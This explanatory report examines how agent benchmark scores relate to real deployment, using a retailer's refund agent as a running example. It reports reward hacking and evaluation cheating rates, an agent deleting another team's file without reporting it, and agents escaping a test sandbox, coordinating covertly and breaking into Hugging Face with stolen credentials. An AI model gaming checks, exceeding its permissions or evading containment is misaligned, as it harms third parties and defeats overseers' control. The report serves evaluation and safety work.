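Some agents take shortcuts more often than others, so benchmark scores are inflated unevenly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The rate below for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker, and the other rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

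| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so a model's rate in a shop could be much higher or lower. The differences between models are still too large to ignore, and they matter for more than the accuracy of test scores. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. An owner who saw a refund agent behave like that would have reason to keep the approval step, whatever the agent scored on other tests.

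*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affects scores by auditing every run of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts cheating in its own tests with an automated monitor and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

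### Do the flaws multiply?

A test can have unrepresentative tasks, unrealistic conditions and a poor grader all at once. Caban proposes a formula for the combined effect. He gives each of three stages a validity between 0 and 1. V1 describes how well the tasks represent the ability, V2 how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V3 how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. His bound on the validity of the whole evaluation is

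V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3.

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, whereas averaging the stages would give 0.75. Caban advises against using a score for a consequential decision without separate validation if the bound is 0.50 or less. Letting a refund agent work unsupervised is presumably such a decision.

Caban calls the model a heuristic and says he has not proved it. It assumes that the losses at each stage are independent. The effect of this assumption is easier to see if each loss is treated as the share of 100 tasks that the stage spoils, though this simplifies his definitions, two of which are coefficients of agreement. If the stages spoil tasks independently, 42 sound tasks remain. If they spoil the same tasks as far as possible, 70 remain, because the simulated customers and the grader spoil only tasks that were already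 bad. If they spoil entirely different tasks, 25 remain. On this reading, 0.42 falls within a range from 0.25 to 0.70 and is not an upper bound.

It is hard to know where in that range a real test would fall. Caban is concerned about evaluators who use one company's models to write the tasks, play the customers and grade the results. The models would share biases, so validity estimates borrowed from other evaluations would be too high. But the flaws could be concentrated in the same few tasks. The lamp with the blurry photo is hard to write as a test case, hard for a simulated customer to act out and hard to grade. If most of the flaws lie in cases like that, the rest of the test may be sound. An owner who got a low figure would then do better to look for the bad tasks than to discount the whole score.

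Caban also doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark. His V3 needs two raters who could disagree, but most of the benchmarks he examined grade with a fixed rule. Some of his inputs are doubtful too. He sets V1 at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks on the basis that an agent could pass 38% of them by doing nothing, but that figure comes from the airline tasks. The retail figure is 6%, which would give a V1 of 0.94. The formula is a useful reminder that moderate flaws at several stages can add up to a serious one, but it isn't ready to be used for setting an autonomy threshold.

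### Repair and ranking

People who rely on public benchmarks can reply that most of these flaws can be fixed, and that even a flawed test may rank models correctly.

There is good evidence for the first half of the reply. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. One kind of attack works by making a database pause, and the grader checked for it by looking for the pause command in the database's log. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it would never run, and this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers also blocked direct access to a server that agents were supposed to reach through the website they were attacking, and success rates fell by a further 10%.

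At least three of the ten benchmarks in their study now have revised versions. Caban describes τ2-bench as a successor to τ-bench with tighter automated grading. For WebArena Verified, pairs of annotators independently rechecked the original tasks and agreed closely. Wilson (2026), in *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast on benchmark cheating, lists a second version of OSWorld with its own environment and evaluation design. But the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ2-bench showed that a new version can still have disputable grading.

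Repairs to a benchmark can also stop working. Shao and colleagues point out that a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed, so they recommend a fresh audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring changes. Repair also deals mainly with tasks that agents can pass for the wrong reasons. Even a flawless version of τ2-bench would still test agents on another organization's refund policy.

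The claim about ranking is harder to settle. Caban grants that flawed evaluations "provide directional signal", and a flaw that affects every agent alike, as a change of harness can, leaves their order intact. But *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that when researchers added stronger tests to two versions of SWE-bench, the rankings changed for 41% of agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. Those percentages may overstate the disruption, because if one agent drops from first place to tenth, ten agents change rank, nine of them by a single place. Many of the changes could be small moves among agents with nearly equal scores.

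Uneven cheating is a more serious threat to rankings. If one model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks honestly and never cheats, while another solves 35% honestly and a further 20% through shortcuts, the second ranks first with 55%. A company that deploys it where the shortcuts don't exist gets the weaker agent. Cheating rates as far apart as those in Gray Swan's test make such a reversal plausible, at least on benchmarks with shortcuts.

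Roig (2025) looked for reversals on routine office work in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*. His company, Kamiwaza AI, ran 35 model configurations on tasks such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases, and changed the details each time so that no model could have memorised the answers. He reports that rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. The company was introducing its own benchmark, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Nearly all the models were open ones from 2024 and 2025, and many were small. Reversals are most likely among models of similar strength, so the result is weak evidence about a choice between models that are years apart.

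The retailer could sensibly use public scores to narrow the field to two or three models, then use its own refund cases to choose among them. The public scores would save it from testing dozens of models, and their flaws would not carry over into the decision about refunds.

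## How evaluators check a benchmark against a deployment

Suppose the retailer has settled on one agent, which scores 84% on a customer-service test. Before relying on that figure, the owner has to compare the test with the job the agent would do alone. The comparison takes seven steps:

1. State the decision that the test has to inform.
2. List the tasks the agent will do, with each task's share of the traffic and the cost of getting it wrong.
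3. List the tools, permissions, data, users and length of run.
4. Match every test item to an entry in the list of tasks.
5. Compare the test's settings with the deployment's: model version, harness, tools, limits on steps and tokens (the units of text a model processes), retries and error conditions.
6. Mark everything in the deployment that no test item covers.
7. Add tests for the gaps, narrow the permission to what the tests cover, or keep the approval step.

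Governments and researchers published advice on several of these steps in 2026, and one research team tried the fourth step across the whole US labour market.

### The decision the test must inform

The retailer is deciding whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. An owner who writes that question down at the start can already see that a test of order lookups won't settle it.

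In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers agents as well as language models and is intended partly for organisations that deploy AI. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST asks evaluators to document how they will use the results and what ability they want to measure, and then to record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is a proxy for it. For the retailer's refund work, a benchmark built on an airline's rules is a proxy, while cases drawn from the retailer's own refunds are a direct measure if the grading is sound.

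The intended use also affects how good the agent has to be. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person reviews, but too little for one that works alone. It recommends that evaluators specify which of these uses a result supports.

NIST AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. Comments closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's list of AI news in early December included no final version. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST has asked the public some of the hardest questions, including how evaluators should choose what to measure for a given goal. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced a newer draft that is open for comment until February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and "uplift" is the extent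 to which AI improves what a person can do. The newer draft is more relevant to staff who work with an agent than to an agent that works without them.

### Describing the work

Even an owner who knows the shop well can find it hard to list the agent's tasks, because the list has to include things that staff do without ever mentioning them. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a method for this, called context specification, in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. It turns the vague concerns of the people who run, use and oversee a system into defined properties and outcomes that an evaluator can observe.

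A team starts by reading documents and logs and interviewing the people who will decide about the system, those who will use it or answer for it, and those who stand to lose from it. The team then groups their concerns, defines each one, and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people care about. It records this in a "Context Brief", along with the workflow, the constraints, the decisions ahead and the indicators that would reveal each concern. In the brief, the team distinguishes between questions an evaluator can answer using the system's outputs (in silico) and those that require watching the system in use (in situ).

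Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a rail operator of 1,000 employees that is considering an AI tool to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. Managers want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which the team records under "productivity". They also worry that staff will rely on the tool and lose their skills, which the team records under "over-reliance". Testing the ranking model alone could not address either concern, because both depend on how busy reviewers use the list. For instance, reviewers may default to the names at the top.

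The rail operator is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that companies that write a Context Brief make better decisions. The constructs are also broad, and Holmes and colleagues leave the choice of metrics to a later stage. Their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge is probably the most useful idea for the retailer. A language model can extract a 30-day limit from the refund policy, but not a clerk's unwritten habit of phoning the warehouse before refunding a parcel marked as lost. When the owner drops the approval step, those calls stop too, unless somebody has put them on the list of tasks.

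Evaluators can answer some questions only once the agent is in use. For example, customers may send more doubtful claims once they learn that refunds arrive within seconds, and a log of past requests won't show that increase.

NIST has also published a draft on designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) announced the draft on August 7 as NIST AI 200-2, with comments open until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft, which explicitly includes agents, describes a four-stage method for producing "Events" and "Tools" that test a system and yield data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. It is more directly relevant to the refund decision than NIST AI 800-2, which is about automated benchmarks, because it starts from what the organisation wants to know.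 Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, emphasises its flexibility. Because the framework is flexible, the owner still has to decide what result would be good enough.

For the refund agent, the description could be short. The owner counts several months of requests by type and estimates what a mistake costs for each type. The agent's tools are an order search and a refund function, and it is allowed to pay up to $100. Its data include the customer's orders but not card numbers. Anyone with an order can use it, including people who are angry, confused or dishonest. Most conversations take a few minutes, though a dispute may last for days. This description covers what the owner intends, and finding out what else the agent could access requires a separate investigation.

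### Matching test items to the work

The evaluator next reads each test item and assigns it to a task on the list. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice on this step. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first best-practice guide. *Best Practice* recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. If a benchmark measures the relevant ability directly, evaluators should also consider how much of the range of relevant tasks it covers and whether its format resembles the intended use.

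The guide warns that deciding to grade automatically can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. The retailer would face that pressure with the broken lamp and its blurry photo. The guide doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret results. It also leaves agent testing largely to other documents, though it notes that many of its practices apply there too. It can therefore help the owner choose a public benchmark, but not decide what permission a score would justify.

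In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, against the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. From the database they built two trees of categories, one for work domains and one for skills. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, which branch into occupations and then into specific tasks. The skill tree starts with four broad kinds of activity and ends in 41 finer ones, such as "getting information". GPT-5 then listed every path through the trees that each benchmark task belonged to.

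The researchers define coverage as

coverage = distinct paths with at least one benchmark task / all paths in the tree.

Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. Skill coverage is higher because a single task usually requires several skills, even when it comes from a narrow occupation.

Those percentages equal 13 out of 23 and 35 out of 41, so the researchers seem to have counted whole job families and the 41 finer skills. If so, a job family with thousands of kinds of task counts as covered once a single benchmark task matches it. The 56.5% figure would then be much worse than it sounds, because it would mean that ten job families had no matching task at all.

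The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management and 0.3% concern legal work. The skills tested are mostly "getting information" and "working with computers", with very little testing of interaction with other people. This makes the benchmarks a poor match for an agent that mostly talks to customers. The researchers think benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to describe and check.

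The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much it covers. GDPval has 220 tasks and covers 47.8% of the domains and 58.5% of the skills. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and covers 26.1% of the domains and 22.0% of the skills, though the researchers mapped only 300 of its tasks.

They sampled the other large benchmarks too, so the results come from mapping 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. For each benchmark, they added tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This saves money, but it can miss rare types of task and so understate coverage.

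Labelling errors probably push the figure the other way. People agreed with the language model's labels about nine times in ten. (The paper's main text gives 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills, while its appendix gives 92% and 93% and describes a different sample.) Because one task is enough to cover a path, a single wrong label can make a path count as covered when no benchmark tests it. A missed label usually doesn't change the count, since another task is likely to fall on the same path. Many of the disagreements involved vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or as programming.

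Errors at this rate hardly weaken the finding that benchmarks concentrate on programming, because the imbalance is so large. They matter more to a retailer with a short list of tasks. If a language model labels a few coat exchanges as refunds, the retailer may believe the benchmark covers a type of refund that it doesn't include. Someone who knows the work can read a few hundred test items, and probably should, using the model's labels as a second opinion.

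A correctly labeled item can still test less than its label suggests. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to an area of work from its representativeness, meaning whether it captures the real scope and complexity of that work. In their sample, 27.0% of tasks required only one skill. For example, an item that tests only whether the policy allows a refund is correctly labeled "refunds", but it leaves out most of the steps at which a refund can go wrong.

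### Weighting the score by the traffic

Once each item has a label, the owner can recalculate the score for the shop's own mix of requests. The figures in this example are invented.

| Type of request | Share of test | Success in test | Share of traffic | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookups | 80% | 90% | 50% | $2 |
| Refunds | 20% | 60% | 30% | $40 |
| Everything else | 0% | unknown | 20% | unknown |

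The test score is 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%. In the shop, lookups and refunds contribute 0.50 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 63 percentage points. The test doesn't cover the remaining 20% of requests. If the agent fails all of them, its success rate in the shop is 63%, and if it handles all of them correctly, the rate is 83%, still slightly below the test score.

The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the traffic is untested. Evaluators can narrow it only by testing that traffic, not by running the same test items more often.

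Suppose a new version of the agent raises success on lookups to 98% but leaves refunds at 60%. The test score rises to 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 60% = 90.4%, and success in use rises to between 67% and 87%. The new version is better, but the owner was deciding about refunds, and the agent still gets 40% of those wrong.

Out of 1,000 requests, the old version makes 50 errors on lookups, costing $100, and 120 on refunds, costing $4,800. The new version makes only 10 errors on lookups, costing $20, but its refund errors still cost $4,800. It scores 6.4 points higher on the test, yet it reduces the cost of known errors by less than 2%, from $4,900 to $4,820.

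The result also depends on the season. If refunds rise to 45% of requests after Christmas and lookups fall to 35%, the old version's success rate drops to between 58.5% and 78.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. An owner whose mix of requests varies should do the calculation for the worst month as well as the average one.

Coverage depends on how the owner counts it. The test includes two of the three types of request, so Wang and colleagues' formula would give 67%. Weighted by traffic, coverage is 80%. Neither figure reflects how much harm mistakes on the untested requests could do. If "everything else" includes changing the delivery address on an expensive order, the untested fifth of traffic may deserve more attention than the traffic the test covers.

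The range from 63% to 83% depends on the agent doing as well on the shop's lookups and refunds as it did on the test's, but real customers' descriptions of their problems may be less clear than those in the test cases. The success rates are also estimates from a limited number of trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators get more accurate results when they make the statistical model behind their analysis explicit. Even the retailer's simple weighted sum relies on such a model, since it treats the test's refunds as a fair sample of the shop's.

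### Success on longer tasks

An average can also hide a difference between short tasks and long ones. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that separates them. They take the record of an agent's run and group its clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity, k, is the number of the smallest such steps it contains. SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the success rate that the user requires. The measure is then

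autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H},

or the highest complexity at which the agent still succeeds often enough. "Autonomy" here means an ability, not a permission to act without approval.

In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm and requires a success rate of 80%. Agents don't reach that rate on tasks this complex, so the recommended step is to split the task into simpler ones. If nobody checks the subtasks, the result can still fall below 80%, since five independent subtasks that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only 77% of the time.

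The researchers applied the measure to the available agent runs on the benchmarks they had mapped. Even in software engineering, where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. In most other domains, apart from business and office work, few tasks went beyond complexity 6, so the results show little about how agents would handle longer jobs. Agents have improved since those runs, so the curves are best read as an example of what an evaluator can plot.

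The formula can mislead when success doesn't fall steadily. For example, an agent might succeed on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step, 74% of three-step, 82% of four-step and 60% of five-step tasks. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it falls below 80% on three-step tasks. A more cautious rule would stop at the last level before success first drops below H, which is 2. Such a case is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with people particularly on simpler tasks.

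There are other reasons not to use the number as a gate. The written definition requires "statistical confidence", but the formula includes no term for it. The researchers checked their complexity levels by asking a language model which of two tasks was more complex, and it agreed with their ordering in 82.6% of comparisons. A task's step count has little to do with its stakes, since paying a refund is one step whether the amount is $10 or $10,000. The retailer could still use the underlying idea by reporting success separately for two-step refunds and ten-step disputes, alongside the cost of an error in each.

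### Comparing the settings

A test with the right mix of tasks can still measure a different agent from the one in the shop. For customer-facing uses, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to approximate the prompts, style of interaction and complexity of real use. It also tells them to record the model version, the company serving the model and all relevant settings. An invented comparison for the refund agent might look like this:

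| Setting | In the test | In the shop | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | High | Low, to save money | Too high |
| Harness | Supplies the order | Agent must find the order | Too high |
| Payment limit | Stated in the instructions | Enforced by code | Too low |
| Attempts | Best of three | One | Too high |
| Payment system | Always works | Sometimes times out | Too high |

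Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because the model's name is the same in both columns. The network notes that higher effort generally improves results at a higher cost, and that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If an owner picks an agent for its score at high effort, then lowers the effort to save money, that score no longer applies to the agent in the shop.

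The choice of harness also affects results. Wang and colleagues could compare harnesses on only a few coding benchmarks. On those, agents tended to perform better in the OpenHands harness than in SWE-agent, especially on tasks of medium complexity. The researchers caution that this pattern may not hold at other levels of complexity.

The harness matters partly because its code makes some of the decisions. If the retailer's harness blocks every payment above $100, the model can't exceed that limit even if it misreads the policy. In a test harness without the block, keeping to the limit depends on the model, so the test may record violations that could never happen in the shop. The test may also miss mistakes that could happen in the shop, for example if its harness retrieves the correct order automatically but the shop's agent has to search for it among several customers with the same name.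 An evaluator can catch both problems by listing every decision in a refund and noting whether the model or the code makes it in the test and in the shop.

Retries can inflate a score. If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works may reasonably care about that figure. A retailer whose agent pays customers needs the success rate for a single attempt, because a failed attempt can send money to the wrong person.

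The Princeton researchers recommend deliberately varying test conditions. Evaluators can reword requests, reorder database fields, or make a tool return errors and time out. In their study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, agents often coped well with faulty systems but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The researchers call their findings preliminary and used only a few benchmarks. Even so, the result suggests that the owner should test many wordings of the same refund request rather than concentrate on system faults.

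Payment systems still need a separate fault test, because a timeout can occur after the money has gone out. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failure and tries again pays the refund twice. Payments also need close attention for the reason reported in the Princeton University comment. The researchers checked τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. They note that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this.

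### Dealing with the gaps

In the invented example, the owner already knows enough to keep the approval step for refunds in general. If a wrong refund costs $40 and the agent gets 40% of refunds wrong, unchecked refunds lose an average of $16 each. A $1 staff check that catches every mistake saves far more than it costs.

More testing is worthwhile only if the results could change the decision. Suppose the owner were deciding whether to let the agent handle all requests alone and wanted an overall success rate of 80%. The tested work contributes 63 percentage points, so the agent would have to succeed on 85% of the untested requests to supply the other 17. Testing those requests could settle that question. It couldn't justify letting the agent pay refunds, because a good result on address changes wouldn't make the agent better at refunds.

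If the owner writes new cases, some must be hidden from the team while it adjusts the agent's instructions, or the instructions may end up fitted to those particular cases. As a starting point, the network's guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, plus a handful for early experiments, but it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 100 refund cases, this split would leave only 20 to 30 for the final result, far too few to show that an agent gets fewer than one refund in 40 wrong.

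Narrowing the agent's permission can be better than more testing. Suppose half of the refund cases are simple returns, such as an unworn coat with a receipt, and the agent gets 98% of them right. The other half involve damage, missing parcels or disputes, and the agent gets 22% of those right. The average is still 60%, but on simple returns the agent meets the standard of one error in 40, if the test includes enough of them. The owner could then let it refund simple returns and leave the rest to staff.

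That arrangement depends on whether the harness or the agent sorts the requests. If the harness checks the date, the price and the warehouse's record of the returned item, the agent cannot pay for a broken lamp by itself. If the agent does the sorting, it may classify the lamp as a simple return, and the 98% no longer applies. The test then has to include difficult cases that look simple, and the owner has to count an error each time the agent fails to pass one on to staff.

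The owner should repeat the affected steps whenever something on either list changes. After a change to a new model version or a lower reasoning effort, the owner should check the settings again and rerun the refund cases. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the test's answers are out of date, and an agent that applies the new policy correctly will fail the old test.

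## The case for testing everything the agent can reach

The retailer's description of the refund agent lists the tools the owner intends it to use. Many AI safety evaluators think tests should also cover everything else those tools and permissions allow, because an agent can act outside its intended tasks. PocketOS's coding agent did this when it used a stray token to delete the live database. The retailer's owner could not learn from a perfect score on refunds whether the refund agent could delete a customer's account.

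### What an agent can do now and what it could gain

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of capability. An absolute capability is anything a system could do with some imaginable set of affordances, such as internet access. A contextual capability is something it could do with the affordances it already has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might gain from its current position. For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a browser it could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

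By these definitions, deleting PocketOS's database was merely reachable until the agent found the token. Someone who checked the agent's permissions that morning would have missed that possibility.

A list of permissions can't fully describe an agent's reach, because reach also depends on how good the model is at finding other ways to act. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers, and which might persuade them to give it internet access. In a more ordinary case, a shop's agent might ask a clerk for the warehouse password so that it can trace a parcel, and the clerk might send it.

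Upgrading to a better model can therefore expand what an agent can reach, even if its permissions stay the same. A higher benchmark score is some evidence that the agent will handle refunds better, but it is also a reason to check again what the agent can reach.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this kind of testing. They wanted developers to ask whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or pursues the wrong goals. They recommended testing models with and without tools, and evaluating any later addition of tools before launch if it could increase the risk. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, some of which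 a user or another AI system might supply.

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, which are much larger than those a shop faces. They also set aside the risk that a model does an important task incompetently, which they thought ordinary accuracy tests would address better. Paying a refund twice by mistake is that kind of failure, so testing everything the agent can reach doesn't replace testing it on refund cases.

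### Test settings depend on the claim

The owner might want to make any of three claims about the agent, each of which needs a different test.

| Claim | Tools in the test | Safeguards | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent handles refunds well | The shop's | As in the shop | One per case |
| The agent can't delete accounts | At least the shop's | Off, unless the claim relies on them | Many |
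| The agent could delete accounts but won't | The shop's, plus an opportunity to delete | As in the shop | Many, in varied situations |

The first claim calls for the matching procedure, in which the evaluator makes the test resemble the shop. The second needs more than resemblance because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can't conclusively show that a system lacks a capability, though they can show that it has one. An agent may fail to delete an account because it had poor instructions or too little time. Evaluators therefore use prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation.

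Suppose a poorly equipped agent finds a way to delete an account in 1% of attempts, and a well-equipped one in 20%. An evaluator who makes 20 independent attempts with the poorly equipped agent has an 82% chance of seeing no deletions. With the well-equipped agent, the chance is about 1%. If the evaluator tests the poorly equipped agent but the retailer deploys the well-equipped one, a test with no deletions is badly misleading about the risk.

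Testing what damage an agent can do reverses some of the advice about testing how well it does its job. Counting the best of three attempts exaggerates how reliably an agent pays refunds, but it is closer to the right figure when testing whether the agent can delete an account, since one deletion is enough to do the damage.

Safeguards need similar care because the right test setup depends on the claim. An evaluator testing the claim that the model doesn't know how to delete an account should turn off anything that would stop it from trying, while one testing the claim that the harness blocks deletions should leave the block on and try hard to get around it.

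Sharkey and colleagues think the third claim is probably harder to establish than a dangerous capability. One success proves that an agent can do something, but evidence that it won't requires a representative sample of situations. Shevlane and colleagues suggest focusing on situations likely to bring out bad behaviour, such as honeypots (planted temptations). The retailer could set up a copy of its systems, leave what looks like an administrator's password in a file there that the agent will read, and see whether the agent uses it. The result is less reassuring if the agent recognised the trap.

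In 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in ChatGPT's harness with ChatGPT's standing instructions. The lower rate is more relevant to what customers might experience, and the higher one to what the model might do if those protections failed. The final rate also depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold fall from 10%, for example, would leave a rate of 0.1%, or 1 run in 1,000.

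### What the rules and developers say

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic risk". It lists a model's capabilities, access to tools and level of human oversight as potential sources of risk. By that reasoning, removing a human approval step changes the risk even if the model and its tools stay the same.

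The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity, which means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. One way developers can demonstrate this is by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. The retailer could use this record to compare the test environment with the shop, but any differences between them would remain.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code asks for elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. Developers can do this by adjusting the computing budget, harness, tools and prompts. Matching the abilities of misusers suits a claim that the model can't help an attacker, and matching the expected context suits a claim about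 ordinary use. If either the expected users or the likely attackers have better tools, a claim that the model can't cause a harm needs the stronger set-up.

The institute also compared the practices of eight developers in 2025. It noted flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and results based on five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar approach. To measure the most its models can do in cybersecurity, it tests them without the filters that stop the released models from pursuing high-risk hacking.

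The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter therefore places no duty on the retailer. But the retailer has to test its own passwords and back-office systems, because the model's developer cannot.

### OpenAI's agents leave a test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated". The agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's network but had no direct access to the internet. OpenAI also intended agents to work separately from one another in most of its tests and training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

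Both assumptions failed. The agents used the software service to leave one another messages and get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks and used login credentials that its users had exposed online to break in. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of the company's live systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its agents four days later.

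The agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said the agent hadn't gone rogue: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." An evaluator who checked only whether the agents' answers were right would have recorded successes.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The software service failed on July 4. Staff closed the weakness they had found and resumed the tests on July 7, but the fix revealed little about how many other routes there were, and agents were back on the internet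 by July 8.

The delay also supports a 2023 recommendation by Sharkey and colleagues that evaluators decide in advance what will happen after a worrying result, such as a halt to deployment, because testing has little point without enforceable plans. The retailer might plan to restore the approval step the same day if the agent ever uses a password nobody gave it.

A shop's refund agent in a production harness is much less likely to behave this way than the agents in this incident. OpenAI had told those agents to hack, had reduced their safeguards, and was running a research model it never planned to release.

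However, some of the other cases in OpenAI's technical report began with much more ordinary work. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. It tried to break through the software service and failed. Another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file of protein data. A third had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.

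A test of spreadsheets or social media posts would ordinarily check only the finished spreadsheet or post. These cases show that an agent can reach more than people assumed it could, even when nobody asked it to attack anything. They come from training runs without the protections OpenAI puts around its products, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would do the same.

The incident also makes tests of dangerous capabilities look riskier. Strong elicitation means giving a capable model good tools and few restraints, and Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test could cause the harm it was meant to detect. The retailer faces a small version of this problem, so an evaluator who urges the agent to steal money should work in a copy of the shop's systems with no real accounts connected.

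### Too many combinations

An obvious objection is that nobody can test everything. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 sets of three. At Ndzomga's median price of $163 for 50 coding tasks, 50 trials of each pair would cost about $31,000 in total, and 50 trials of each set of three about $186,000. The owner would also have to pay for writing the tests and for rerunning them after each upgrade.

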